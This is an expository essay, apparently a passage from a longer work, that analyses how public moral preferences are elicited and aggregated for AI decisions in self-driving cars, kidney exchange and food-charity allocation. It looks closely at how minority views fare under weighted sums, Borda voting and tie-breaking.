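The function m_x describes how the event and the three other influences produce a mental state in person x, and v_x converts that state into a score. Since the influences change, the same person may score the same event differently later.

The information about agent, act and victim comes from dyadic morality, a theory by the psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. They argue that people compare an act with a template in which an intentional agent harms a vulnerable victim, and judge the act more immoral the more closely it seems to fit. Culture influences who seems vulnerable and what seems harmful, so people with the same template can disagree. Discussion can also make them see more harm over time and push their judgements further apart.

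The main rival to dyadic morality is moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists. It explains moral judgement by several separate concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Suppose someone burns their country's flag in private. According to moral foundations theory, people can condemn this as disloyal without believing that it hurts anyone, whereas according to dyadic morality, people who condemn it do perceive a victim, perhaps the nation itself.

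Schein and Gray found that how quickly people call an act immoral predicts how quickly they call it harmful. This fits their theory, but people may also call an act harmful because they have already condemned it. The study compared liberals and conservatives, so it is better evidence that the template is shared across political camps than that it is shared across cultures.

Cultural differences alone don't show which theory is right, because both allow for them. Schein and Gray expect cultures to differ in which acts they see as harmful, and moral foundations theorists expect them to emphasise different foundations. The Moral Machine's country clusters don't help either, because someone dies in every dilemma. A better test would be to ask people in many cultures about acts without an obvious victim, and compare their ratings of harm with their ratings of wrongness.

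Other accounts of moral judgement also go beyond harm. Aliman and Kester (2022), in *Moral programming*, discuss a theory that people learn to classify acts as wrong much as they learn other categories. In connection with this theory, they cite a finding that people tend to judge a moral event with more detachment when they read about it in a second language.

The dispute affects which attributes a utility function needs. If moral foundations theory is right and designers include only harm, the function will leave out the views of people who care about loyalty or purity.

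### From one person to a society

Nobody can score every possible event, so Aliman and Kester propose an approximation for each domain, such as driving. It involves four steps:

1. Society agrees on a measure for checking whether the function works, such as satisfaction with the AI system over time.
2. Society agrees on a list of scientifically measurable parameters that may count. These can be emotional, cultural, social, political or legal.
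3. Each person chooses parameters from the list and assigns them weights that sum to one. Each person also chooses a preference function for each parameter, which says how its value rises or falls with the measurement.
4. The system adds up everyone's scores.

In symbols, the result for N people is

U_total(s, a, s′) = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢⁿ fᵢⁿ(Cᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is a parameter or a cluster of related ones, wᵢⁿ is the weight that person n gives it, and fᵢⁿ is that person's preference function. People have to agree on the list of parameters, how to add them up and how to measure success, but not on the weights. Aliman and Kester compare this to voting where each person divides one vote among several concerns. They also allow representative experts to stand in for the public, in which case minority views count only if the experts include them.

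By this stage, the formula leaves out most of the psychology. A person's bodily state and past experience enter it only through their influence on that person's weights and preference functions, or as agreed parameters.

### Seven people against three

Suppose that ten people use two parameters, each measured from 0 to 1. The first is physical safety, and the second is how well an action protects people who did not cause the danger. Seven people give these parameters weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the other three give them 0.1 and 0.9. If everyone uses the same linear preference functions, the total weights are:

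- physical safety: 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.1 = 5.9
- protecting the blameless: 7 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 = 4.1

Dividing by ten gives the average weights, 0.59 and 0.41, so the formula is equivalent to averaging weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for the Moral Machine. This also holds for curved preference functions, as long as everyone uses the same ones.

Now suppose that a car must choose between options A and B:

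| Option | Safety | Protecting the blameless | Score from the seven | Score from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.46 | 1.08 | 6.54 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.78 | 2.04 | 5.82 |

The three prefer B, but A wins. If B scored 0.9 on protecting the blameless, its total would be 6.64 and it would win. In general, the three win a dispute when B's lead on the second parameter is more than 1.44 times A's lead on safety. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, as in the model by Feffer and colleagues, they win 30 percent of disputes. This is exactly their proportional share, and better than losing seven to three every time in a vote by models.

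This result depends on how people divide their weights. When weights must sum to one, people who concentrate on one parameter shift the average more than people who spread their weights. If three people put everything on one parameter and seven divide their weights equally, the three win 37 percent of disputes. If the seven concentrate their weights and the three divide theirs equally, the three win 22 percent.

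The rule does have an advantage over weights estimated from choices. Everyone's weights sum to one, so a distracted person's inconsistent answers don't reduce their influence. But the scale of each parameter still matters. If the designers halve the scale for protecting the blameless, so that it runs from 0 to 0.5, its total weight in effect falls from 4.1 to 2.05.

### Whether the proposal protects the three

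Individual preference functions can help the three. Suppose they regard any score below 0.5 on protecting the blameless as worthless and any score above it as fully satisfactory. Option B then beats option A by 6.63 to 5.73. The three have concentrated their influence on the threshold that matters most to them, but they give up influence elsewhere because they no longer distinguish between 0.6 and 0.9.

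A different curve could hurt the three. If their preference function were the square root of the score, the gap between 0.3 and 0.7 would shrink from 0.4 to 0.29, and A would win more easily. The seven can also apply the same kind of threshold to safety. If they set it anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, A wins by 6.29 to 3.83, even when the three keep their own threshold.

The formula also sets no common range for the preference functions. Someone whose functions run from 0 to 10 has ten times the influence of someone whose functions run from 0 to 1, even though each person's weights sum to one. Designers would have to fix the range, or people could exaggerate just as they can when the length of a weight vector is free.

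Legal constraints offer stronger protection. Aliman and Kester allow legal rules to restrict what the machine may do, regardless of the totals. A law requiring a score of at least 0.5 on protecting the blameless would rule out option A. But this law helps the three only because it matches their view, and a law requiring at least 0.6 on safety would rule out option B.

Aliman and Kester also want society to update the function regularly, as in elections. If nobody changes their mind, every round gives the same totals of 5.9 and 4.1. If two people joined the minority, there would be five on each side, and protecting the blameless would count more than safety, by 5.5 to 4.5. Regular updating gives a minority a chance to persuade others. Unlike the proportional voting rules tested by Chandak and colleagues, it doesn't compensate the minority for earlier defeats, and a change between rounds may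 only mean that people's answers are unstable.

### Checking the result against well-being

Before a machine goes into use, Aliman and Kester would show people simulations of future events, as films or in virtual reality, and measure how pleasant or unpleasant the experience is from moment to moment. They then add this up over time and over people:

U_simulated(s, a, s′) ≈ Σₙ ∫ Iₙ(t) dt

Iₙ(t) is how pleasant person n finds the experience at time t. Once the machine is in use, society checks the measure it agreed on at the start, such as satisfaction or well-being.

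Both checks can hide the same minority as the function they are meant to test. If satisfaction rises by 1 point for each of the seven and falls by 2 points for each of the three, the total still rises by 1. The check would need to report results for the three separately, so the designers would first have to know who the three are.

Adding up pleasantness over time causes a further problem. A film that is equally unpleasant throughout gets twice as bad a score if it lasts twice as long, so the simulations would need to be the same length. People who react more strongly to films would also have more influence on the total.

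Aliman and Kester also present the well-being goal as a way to reduce the variety of moral judgements that the function has to represent. They suggest that people who live well in similar surroundings will have more similar experiences, and that their moral views may converge as a result. If this worked, minorities would lose fewer disputes, but only because fewer people held minority views. Someone who values moral diversity for its own sake would count that as a loss.

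### What later experiments tested

The 2019 proposal leaves the first experiments to future work. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, tested a way to choose the attributes. They asked 100 people recruited on a campus to rate from 1 to 5 how relevant each attribute was to various traffic situations. In life-or-death situations, physical harm scored highest, at 4.61, and social status lowest, at 1.86. Protecting the car from damage scored 2.01 in those situations and 3.80 in ordinary driving. About half the participants thought the list was incomplete, and the researchers added environmental harm and energy efficiency, which participants had suggested.

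Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) then estimated weights in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, 78 percent of them students, and excluded two who failed the attention checks. Each participant faced 24 dilemmas, with options described by six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, legality, environmental harm and "fair innings", the idea that someone who has had a full life has less claim to be spared.

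The resulting function has two stages. If one option involves no harm or a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the car chooses the less harmful one. Otherwise it compares weighted sums, with one set of weights for dangerous situations and another for ordinary ones. The main experiment couldn't test the first stage, because the researchers never put minor and serious harm in the same dilemma. They based that stage on how people behaved in a pilot study.

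For the second stage, the researchers pooled all the participants' answers in a logit model. This left out the distinctive feature of the 2019 proposal, which was giving each person their own weights and preference function. They chose the simpler model because models of individual differences need larger samples. The model predicted 63.8 percent of choices between two options, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

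Participants often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.67 for even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues interpret this as sincere moral disagreement and say that their function represents only the central tendency of the group. They suggest looking for subgroups and giving each its own function. So far, the experiment shows that researchers can estimate an average function for students, but not that the proposal preserves the variety it was meant to capture.

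We can also learn little about culture or emotion from the experiments. The main sample came from one university, and participants read tables of attributes without having their feelings measured. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) compared three-dimensional animations with schematic drawings. The researchers cite that work when they report that more immersive formats often lead to more utilitarian answers. The planned use of virtual reality could therefore change the weights.

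### Explaining a judgement and giving it weight

The proposal combines two claims: that emotion and culture help explain people's moral judgements, and that they should influence a machine's decisions. Psychology can support the first claim, but the second needs a moral argument.

If Barrett is right, a person's bodily state, such as hunger, can affect a moral judgement, so an accurate model of the judgement might have to include whether the person had eaten. But hardly anyone would want a car's choice of whom to spare to depend on whether the survey respondents were hungry.

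A list of "affective parameters" could include both the grief of a victim's family and the disgust that a respondent feels towards a homeless person. The grief is part of the harm that a crash causes, and most people would want a decision to take it into account. The disgust may explain why the respondent would spare someone else, but it gives the car no reason to do the same.

Culture raises the same difficulty. Knowing where people grew up may help researchers estimate those people's moral weights, as in partial pooling, but a utility function that reproduces a culture's judgements also reproduces its prejudices.

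Participants in the Dutch study made this distinction. In dangerous situations, a severe traffic violation by the car lowered an option's score by 1.87, one of the largest effects, yet 21 percent of participants said legality should never count. Age also influenced participants' choices, although many found it ethically problematic to favour the young. A function fitted to the choices includes legality and age, but not participants' reservations about them.

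Aliman and Kester call their framework non-normative, and in 2022 they compared it to an empty scaffold that its users fill in. That claim is consistent as long as the framework only describes judgements, but once a machine acts on the total, someone has decided that the parameters in it should count.

Gros and colleagues leave this decision to the legislator. Aliman and Kester leave it to the second of their four steps, in which society agrees on the list of parameters, but they do not specify how many people have to agree. If a majority is enough, the seven can remove the protection of blameless people from the list, and the three will be unable to enter their 0.9. If everyone has to agree, any one of the seven can keep that parameter off the list. If anyone may add a parameter, the three can include theirs, but someone else can also require the car to consider the victims' religion.

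## Public preferences for who gets a kidney

Aliman and Kester leave open how a society would agree on the attributes that may count. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public which attributes should decide who gets a kidney. They then estimated weights from the choices of a separate group and simulated the transplants that would result. Several of the same researchers later found that many people change their answers to such questions from day to day, follow rules that a weighted sum does not describe, or would rather flip a coin.

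### Where the weights enter

Many people who need a kidney know someone who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade. If Ana's donor can give to Ben and Ben's donor can give to Ana, both patients receive a kidney. Three or four pairs can also trade in a circle. Larger circles are impractical because all the operations have to happen at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has received a kidney.

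Finding the best set of trades in a large pool is too hard for a person, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use software. Most exchanges give each possible transplant a weight, and the software looks for the set of trades with the highest total weight. In the United States, a committee sets these weights based on factors such as which hospital registered the pair and whether the patient has ever donated an organ.

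Suppose that Ana has blood type A and a donor with type B, while Ben and Carl both have type B and donors with type A. Ana's pair can trade with Ben's or with Carl's, but not with both. Either trade produces two transplants, so something else has to decide between Ben and Carl. Freedman and colleagues used the public's weights only for ties of this kind:

1. The software finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney.
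2. Among all the sets of trades that reach this number, it chooses the one whose recipients have the highest total score.

### How the public chose the attributes

In 2016 and 2017, the researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked 100 people to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. The most common answers were:

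| Attribute | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health that people can control, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health unrelated to kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |

Freedman and colleagues kept the top three. The figure for age is probably too high, because the instructions gave age as an example. The other figures reflect what came to respondents' minds, so more people might have approved of using criminal records if asked directly.

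This procedure selects attributes by popularity. The 18 people who wanted dependents to count could not have expressed that view in the next survey, and neither could the 10 who thought age should not count. Most participants also rejected race as an attribute, and leaving it out prevented any racial bias in their choices from receiving a separate weight.

### Eight types of patient

The researchers gave each attribute two values. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These values combine into eight types of patient, which form 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people each judged all 28 pairs, making 8,092 choices in total.

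Freedman and colleagues pooled these choices in a Bradley-Terry model. They wrote it in a form where the scores are multiplied instead of added:

chance of choosing X over Y = score of X / (score of X + score of Y)

The additive form of the model uses the logarithms of these scores. The table shows how often respondents chose each type, its score, and whether it received more or fewer kidneys in simulations when the software used the scores than when it ignored them.

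| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Chosen | Score | Kidneys received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 94.0% | 1.000 | more |
| 30 | rare | yes | 76.8% | 0.236 | more |
| 30 | frequent | no | about 63% | 0.103 | more |
| 70 | rare | no | 56.1% | 0.070 | fewer |
| 30 | frequent | yes | 43.5% | 0.036 | fewer |
| 70 | rare | yes | 36.3% | 0.024 | fewer |
| 70 | frequent | no | 23.6% | 0.011 | fewer |
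| 70 | frequent | yes | 6.4% | 0.003 | fewer |

The researchers also fitted scores that depend only on three weights, one per attribute. The published table appears to list these scores against the wrong types, since no three weights would produce them as printed. Once rearranged, they are close to the scores above. For example, a 30-year-old frequent drinker with cancer scores 0.038 instead of 0.036. On the additive scale, the rearranged scores give weights of about −2.4 for being 70, −2.0 for frequent drinking and −1.2 for cancer.

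Each simulation covered five years of daily matching, and the researchers ran 20 with the scores and 20 without. About 61.7 percent of patients found a match either way. Every type had roughly the same chance without the scores, but with them the most popular type found a match nearly twice as often as the least popular one. Healthy 70-year-olds who rarely drank also fared worse with the scores, although respondents had chosen them in most of their comparisons, because three other types ranked above them.

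Almost all of the scores' effect was on pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient.

### Nine times as often, but not nine times as valuable

If 90 percent of people choose one patient over another, the formula gives the first patient nine times the score of the second, even if those people think the first patient's claim is only slightly better.

In the table, the most popular patient has more than four times the score of the next and about 360 times the score of the last. If the software maximized the total score, it would save one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank (1.000) rather than four otherwise identical patients with skin cancer in remission (4 × 0.236 = 0.944). Respondents had not approved such a trade, because every question compared one patient with one other. Freedman and colleagues therefore considered the scores appropriate only for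 breaking ties.

Even in a tie, the size of the scores can matter when several patients are involved. One set of trades might save one patient of the most popular type and one of the least popular, while another saves two patients of the second type. The first set has the higher total score, 1.003 to 0.472. The researchers also tried scores that kept the same ranking but fell in equal small steps from 1 to 0.993. With these, the second set has the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993. In the simulations, however, both versions of the scores led to almost the same results, so the results depended almost entirely on how the types were ranked.

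US organ policymakers have instead asked people directly how important each criterion is. According to *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026), they used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two criteria at a time and state how much more important one is. This measures the strength of people's preferences, but it also lets them exaggerate. The paper warns that a poorly designed method can distort a community's values, and recommends accounting for strategic answers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also addresses how to elicit preferences about heart transplants.

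### What tie-breaking does and doesn't limit

Because the scores only break ties, they never reduce the number of patients who get a kidney on a given day to favour more popular patients. Patients whom most respondents disfavoured still receive kidneys whenever the largest set of trades requires it.

But in a tie between two patients, the one with the lower score always loses. According to the fitted scores, about 60 percent of answers favour a 30-year-old frequent drinker with cancer over a 70-year-old with cancer who rarely drank. The younger patient wins all of these ties, and the other 40 percent of answers have no effect. A type of patient that most respondents rank last can lose every tie. A patient who loses stays in the pool and may get a kidney later, but waiting is dangerous for someone with kidney failure.

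As a remedy, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) replaces the single set of scores with a bell curve of weights fitted to the same people's answers. Whenever a new pair joins the pool, the software draws a set of weights from the curve and uses it to score everyone who could receive that donor's kidney. Most draws favour the popular types, but a few favour others. In 50 simulated runs, the share of patients who found a match stayed at about 62 percent. Each type's chance of a match was between its chance under the fixed scores and its chance when the software ignored types.

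Freedman measured success by how the drawn weights ranked each recipient's type, from 1 for the most preferred to 8 for the least. The median rank was 3.24 with drawn weights, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 without scores. This test favours the new method, since only that method is designed to satisfy the drawn weights. A better argument for it is that minority views sometimes determine who receives a kidney, as they do when a randomly chosen person decides. The usual objection that such a method leaves too much to chance is weaker here, because the choice between tied patients would be arbitrary without scores.

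### When people may flip a coin

Freedman and colleagues made people choose even if they thought neither patient had a better claim. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) tested how much this matters. In a pilot study, 60 people judged 15 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. Another 62 people judged the same pairs but could also choose to flip a coin.

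| Answer | Had to choose | Could flip a coin |
|---|---|---|
| The more popular patient | 83% | 62% |
| The less popular patient | 17% | 8% |
| Flip a coin | not offered | 30% |

If people who flip a coin were indifferent, half of them would pick each patient when forced to choose, and the less popular patients would have received about 23 percent of the forced choices. They received only 17 percent. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 70 percent of the people who would have flipped a coin picked the more popular patient when they had to choose.

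In one pair of patients, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose (90 percent) picked the same patient, which is enough to give that patient nine times the other's score. Of the 62 people who could also flip a coin, 35 flipped it and only 22 picked that patient. People seem nearly unanimous when they are forced to choose, but most of those offered the coin wanted both patients to have an equal chance. McElfresh and colleagues describe the same pattern for two patients who are identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other had four.

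As in Bigman and Gray's surveys about cars, forcing a choice can therefore hide people who would treat both sides equally. In the kidney case, these people were a minority overall, and when forced to choose, most were counted as supporters of the patient the majority preferred.

People may flip a coin for different reasons, though. They may see hardly any difference between the patients, find both claims too strong to refuse, or not want to be responsible for the decision. McElfresh and colleagues turned such explanations into five mathematical models and tested them in a larger study, in which 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients and could flip a coin instead of choosing. The researchers set aside 26 people who never flipped. Of the remaining 106, 29 were best fitted by a model in which people flip when the two patients' scores are close, and 22 by one in which people flip when both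 scores are high. A neural network, which doesn't explain why people flip, fitted best for another 30. It is hard to be sure about individuals because each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers, but the assumption that people flip only in close cases evidently doesn't fit everyone.

None of this shows how many people reject an attribute altogether. Someone who flips a coin between patients who have three and four drinks may only think the difference is too small to matter. Researchers could find out by offering the option of a coin flip between patients who differ greatly in one attribute and are otherwise the same. A person who still flips a coin between a patient who has one drink a month and one who has five a day probably thinks drinking should not count.

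### Asking the same question again

Disagreement in a survey could also come from people who have no settled view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this by asking people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and attributes in a different order. In the larger of two studies, the researchers recruited 82 people, showed them each of the six pairs twice per session, and analysed data from the 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

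For each repeated pair, the researchers calculated how often a person gave their own more common answer. This figure, which can't fall below 50 percent, averaged more than 99 percent for three easy pairs and between 86 and 88 percent for three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

In the most evenly divided pair, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The other would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The first patient received 52.9 percent of the choices. People answered this pair more than once, and they gave their own more common answer 86.4 percent of the time. Random answers would have produced a figure of about 60 percent, so most of this disagreement was between people who usually stuck to their view.

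The remaining noise makes minorities hard to identify. If 10 percent of people prefer one patient, 90 percent prefer the other, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14 percent of the time, a single survey would show 21 percent support for the minority's patient. More than half of that support would come from the majority. Repeating the questions would separate the two groups.

Noise can do more damage when one group answers less consistently than another. If 55 percent of people prefer patient A but choose A only 80 percent of the time, while the other 45 percent prefer B and choose B 95 percent of the time, A receives only 46 percent of the choices and loses despite majority support. Boerstler and colleagues found that individuals' consistency on the controversial pairs ranged from 50 to 100 percent. They did not compare groups, so it is unknown whether people with unusual moral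 views answer less consistently than others.

Haste doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they were less consistent when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores (a rank correlation of 0.54 between consistency and the difference in scores). This makes weights harder to estimate, because close calls reveal the most about how a person trades one attribute against another.

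The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4 percent. This small gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each single-session model used only a tenth of the person's answers or a little more, while each model in the comparison between people used all of that person's sessions. Even simulated respondents who followed a fixed rule perfectly reached only 88.6 percent agreement between sessions.

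### Rules that a weighted sum misses

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to learn how people reach their answers (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). They asked each person which attributes should count, then discussed three pairs of patients, including two of the controversial pairs from the earlier study.

Many interviewees said weighting attributes came closest to what they did, but they could not give precise weights. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted waiting time only after about five years, ignored small differences, or considered children only if the patient was young enough for the children to need care.

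A weighted sum can misjudge such a person. Suppose that having any dependents adds 1 to a patient's score, however many there are. If the model has to use a fixed weight per dependent, the closest fit across patients with none, one and two is 0.5 each. The model then scores a patient with two dependents 0.5 higher than a patient with one. If the patient with one dependent has waited longer, and the extra wait is worth 0.3, the model chooses the patient with two dependents, while the person would choose the patient who has waited longer.

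It is less clear how often this happens. Boerstler and colleagues found that their models fit no better when they included the patients' actual attribute values as well as the differences between them. Interviewees may also describe a neater rule than the one they use. But a better description need not make predictions worse. When Cousins and colleagues fitted individual rules to the kidney choices of two groups, one of 15 people and one of 40, their models were at least as accurate as the alternatives.

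People can also give the same answer for different reasons. In the evenly divided pair described above, one interviewee chose the first patient because of the longer wait, and another because that patient had a dependent. They would disagree about a patient with a long wait and no dependents, but counting answers to the first pair would group them together.

In the interviews, people also raised objections that a forced choice could not record. Four rejected or doubted the use of dependents, partly because it seemed unfair to patients without children. Five worried about age discrimination. Some would give little or no weight to attributes that seemed unfair, or would use them only to break ties, as Freedman and colleagues did with all of their attributes.

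While explaining their reasons, four interviewees changed their minds about whether an attribute mattered. One first said that working hours after a transplant should not count, but later treated them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. A model fitted to all of this person's answers would treat the change as noise, though the later view may be more considered.

Repeated questions can help distinguish indecision from a change of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants faced the same six kidney choices twice in every session. Someone who answers the same choice differently within one session is probably undecided, while someone who consistently gives one answer in early sessions and the other in later ones has probably changed their mind. If people who have thought longest about a question tend to reach an unusual view, a survey that records only first reactions will understate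 how many people would hold that view after reflection.

Keswani and colleagues suggest combining such interviews with citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses a policy and tries to reach agreement. People who reject an attribute could explain why before the list is final. They might persuade others, but a majority could still outvote them.

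## A food charity whose stakeholders voted through models

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers decide which organisation receives each donation. On a busy day a dispatcher handles more than 100 donations and often makes the most convenient choice, so 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas might mean longer drives for the volunteers.

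*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project in which the charity's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff addressed this trade-off. The researchers built a model of each participant, and the models voted on every donation. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), who worked on the same project, call this approach virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*.

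### Building the models

In an earlier study, the researchers had asked the charity's stakeholders what makes an allocation fair. They kept the attributes that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data:

- the travel time between donor and recipient
- the number of people the recipient organisation serves
- the income, poverty rate and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood
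- how recently and how often it had received donations
- whether the donated food was common, such as bread, or less common, such as meat.

They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might hint at the clients' race, gender or age. The final list also omits how quickly an organisation could hand out food, although participants had considered it important.

Twenty-four people took part. A couple shared one model, so there were 23 models, which the researchers built in three steps:

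1. Participants made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients while thinking aloud. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers, using the same model as Noothigattu and colleagues.
2. Participants who continued also wrote a scoring rule, giving points for each attribute. Thirteen people then made another 50 to 100 choices to retrain their fitted model.
3. Participants judged 50 new pairs, looked at where the two models disagreed, and chose the one that represented them better, without knowing which was which.

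On the new pairs, the fitted models predicted 83 percent of answers on average, and the scoring rules predicted 78 percent. Ten of the 15 people who reached the third step chose the fitted model. One recipient chose his own rule even though it was less accurate (76 percent against 90), because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case judgements.

The two methods could also produce different priorities for the same person. When one staff member compared pairs, she thought of daily operations and emphasised travel time, but her scoring rule put more weight on income and poverty. She chose the fitted model as more realistic.

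The third step protects people with unusual views by letting them reject a model that misrepresents them. One volunteer's fitted model predicted 56 percent of her answers, hardly better than chance, while her scoring rule predicted 80 percent. However, eight of the 23 models represented people who had left before this step.

### Shares of the vote

For each donation, every model ranks the available organisations, and the Borda count combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve and makes the final decision.

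All but one participant thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. Lee and colleagues averaged the shares that participants proposed and divided each group's votes evenly among its models:

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

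Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the largest share because the staff know the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share or one tied for smallest, since donors' involvement ends when the food leaves their premises.

### Effects and deployment

The researchers ran the system on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers:

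| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Donations to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |

The models would have sent more food to poorer areas without making drives longer. But the test doesn't show that voting caused this improvement, because the researchers did not test averaged weights on the same donations. All the groups gave distance a high weight and favoured needier recipients, so an average might have done as well. The simulation also included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, such as opening hours.

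The researchers built the tool into the charity's software, but in 2019 they still described deploying it in the field as their next step. Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, presented only the results from historical data in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture on the project.

A simpler tool did reach the dispatchers. Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that the charity uses, worked with Lee on the research behind a feature called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* explains that the feature removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then favours those that are nearby or have not received a donation for a while. It doesn't yet use data on food insecurity, and Food Rescue Hero mentions no individual models or voting shares. The feature therefore uses some of the attributes from the research, but apparently not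 the voting.

### Voting compared with averaging

When stakeholders' models vote between only two options, a united minority of 30 percent loses every dispute with the majority. If the stakeholders' weights are averaged instead, the minority wins about 26 percent of disputes, assuming its weights are unrelated to the majority's. But a food charity chooses among hundreds of organisations, so the Borda count can select a compromise.

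Suppose that 70 percent of the votes rank pantry P first and pantry Q second, while the other 30 percent rank Q first and P last. The average points per vote depend on how many pantries are on the list:

| Pantries on the list | Points for P | Points for Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | P |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | P |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | Q |
| 10 | 6.3 | 8.3 | Q |

With m pantries, Q wins whenever the majority's share is below (m − 1)/m, so with ten pantries even an 89 percent majority would not get its first choice. Similarly, in the project, the top twelve organisations often included no group's favourite.

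As in the earlier Borda example, options that nobody ranks first can change the winner. Whoever decides which organisations are eligible therefore has some control over the outcome.

With many options, Borda voting can come close to averaging. Suppose that 70 percent of the votes consider only distance, 30 percent consider only poverty, and the two are unrelated. An organisation's Borda score is then roughly proportional to

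0.7 × its percentile for distance + 0.3 × its percentile for poverty

This is a weighted average of the two groups' concerns. Among all pairs of organisations on which the groups disagree, the final ranking matches the minority's preference in about 26 percent, the same share as under averaging.

One advantage of Borda voting is that all models with the same number of votes assign the same range of points. People therefore don't lose influence when inconsistent answers shrink their weights, and they can't gain influence by making all their weights larger. *A knapsack for collective decision-making* (2024) reports that in simulations of groups choosing projects, the fixed range limited the damage from groups with very inaccurate estimates. In some other settings, the Borda count performed worst of all the methods.

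The disadvantage is that ranks hide how much is at stake. If three pantries are 5, 5.1 and 20 miles away, the step from the first to the second counts as much as the step from the second to the third. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) contains a proof that limits the resulting loss when people vote with the kind of randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The total utility of the best option can be at most

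β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times that of the Borda winner, where β measures how closely votes follow utilities. For β = 5, the limit is about 5.1. It rises as people become more consistent, because consistent votes reveal less about how much people mind. The food charity's models rank strictly by score, which corresponds to an infinite β, so the formula sets no limit for them.

### When the models make mistakes

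The models predicted about 90 percent of pairwise choices correctly, according to Kahng and colleagues, who asked which voting rules would still give the right result despite the errors. They assumed that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of that voter's true ranking:

probability of a predicted ranking ∝ φ^(number of pairs in the wrong order)

In the Mallows model, the predictions are nearly perfect if φ is close to 0 and random if it is 1.

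Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda count is robust to such errors. If one option's average score is far enough ahead of another's, the chance that errors reverse the order of the two shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Errors move an option up in some rankings and down in others, so its total score changes little.

They also proved that this does not hold for rules that follow pairwise majorities. Suppose there are ten pantries, 60 percent of voters rank P just above Q, and 40 percent rank Q first and P last. If the models get neighbouring pantries in the wrong order 20 percent of the time, but almost never confuse first place with last, only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of the predicted rankings put P above Q. Adding more voters would not restore the majority for P.

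The Borda count puts Q ahead whether it uses the true rankings or the predicted ones. It is robust in the sense that prediction errors rarely change its result, but in this example 60 percent of voters would prefer the opposite result.

In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, reversals quickly became less likely as the difference in average scores grew. This was also true when 30 or 50 percent of the voters held roughly the opposite ranking to the rest. The simulations measured whether errors changed the result, not how often the minority got what it wanted.

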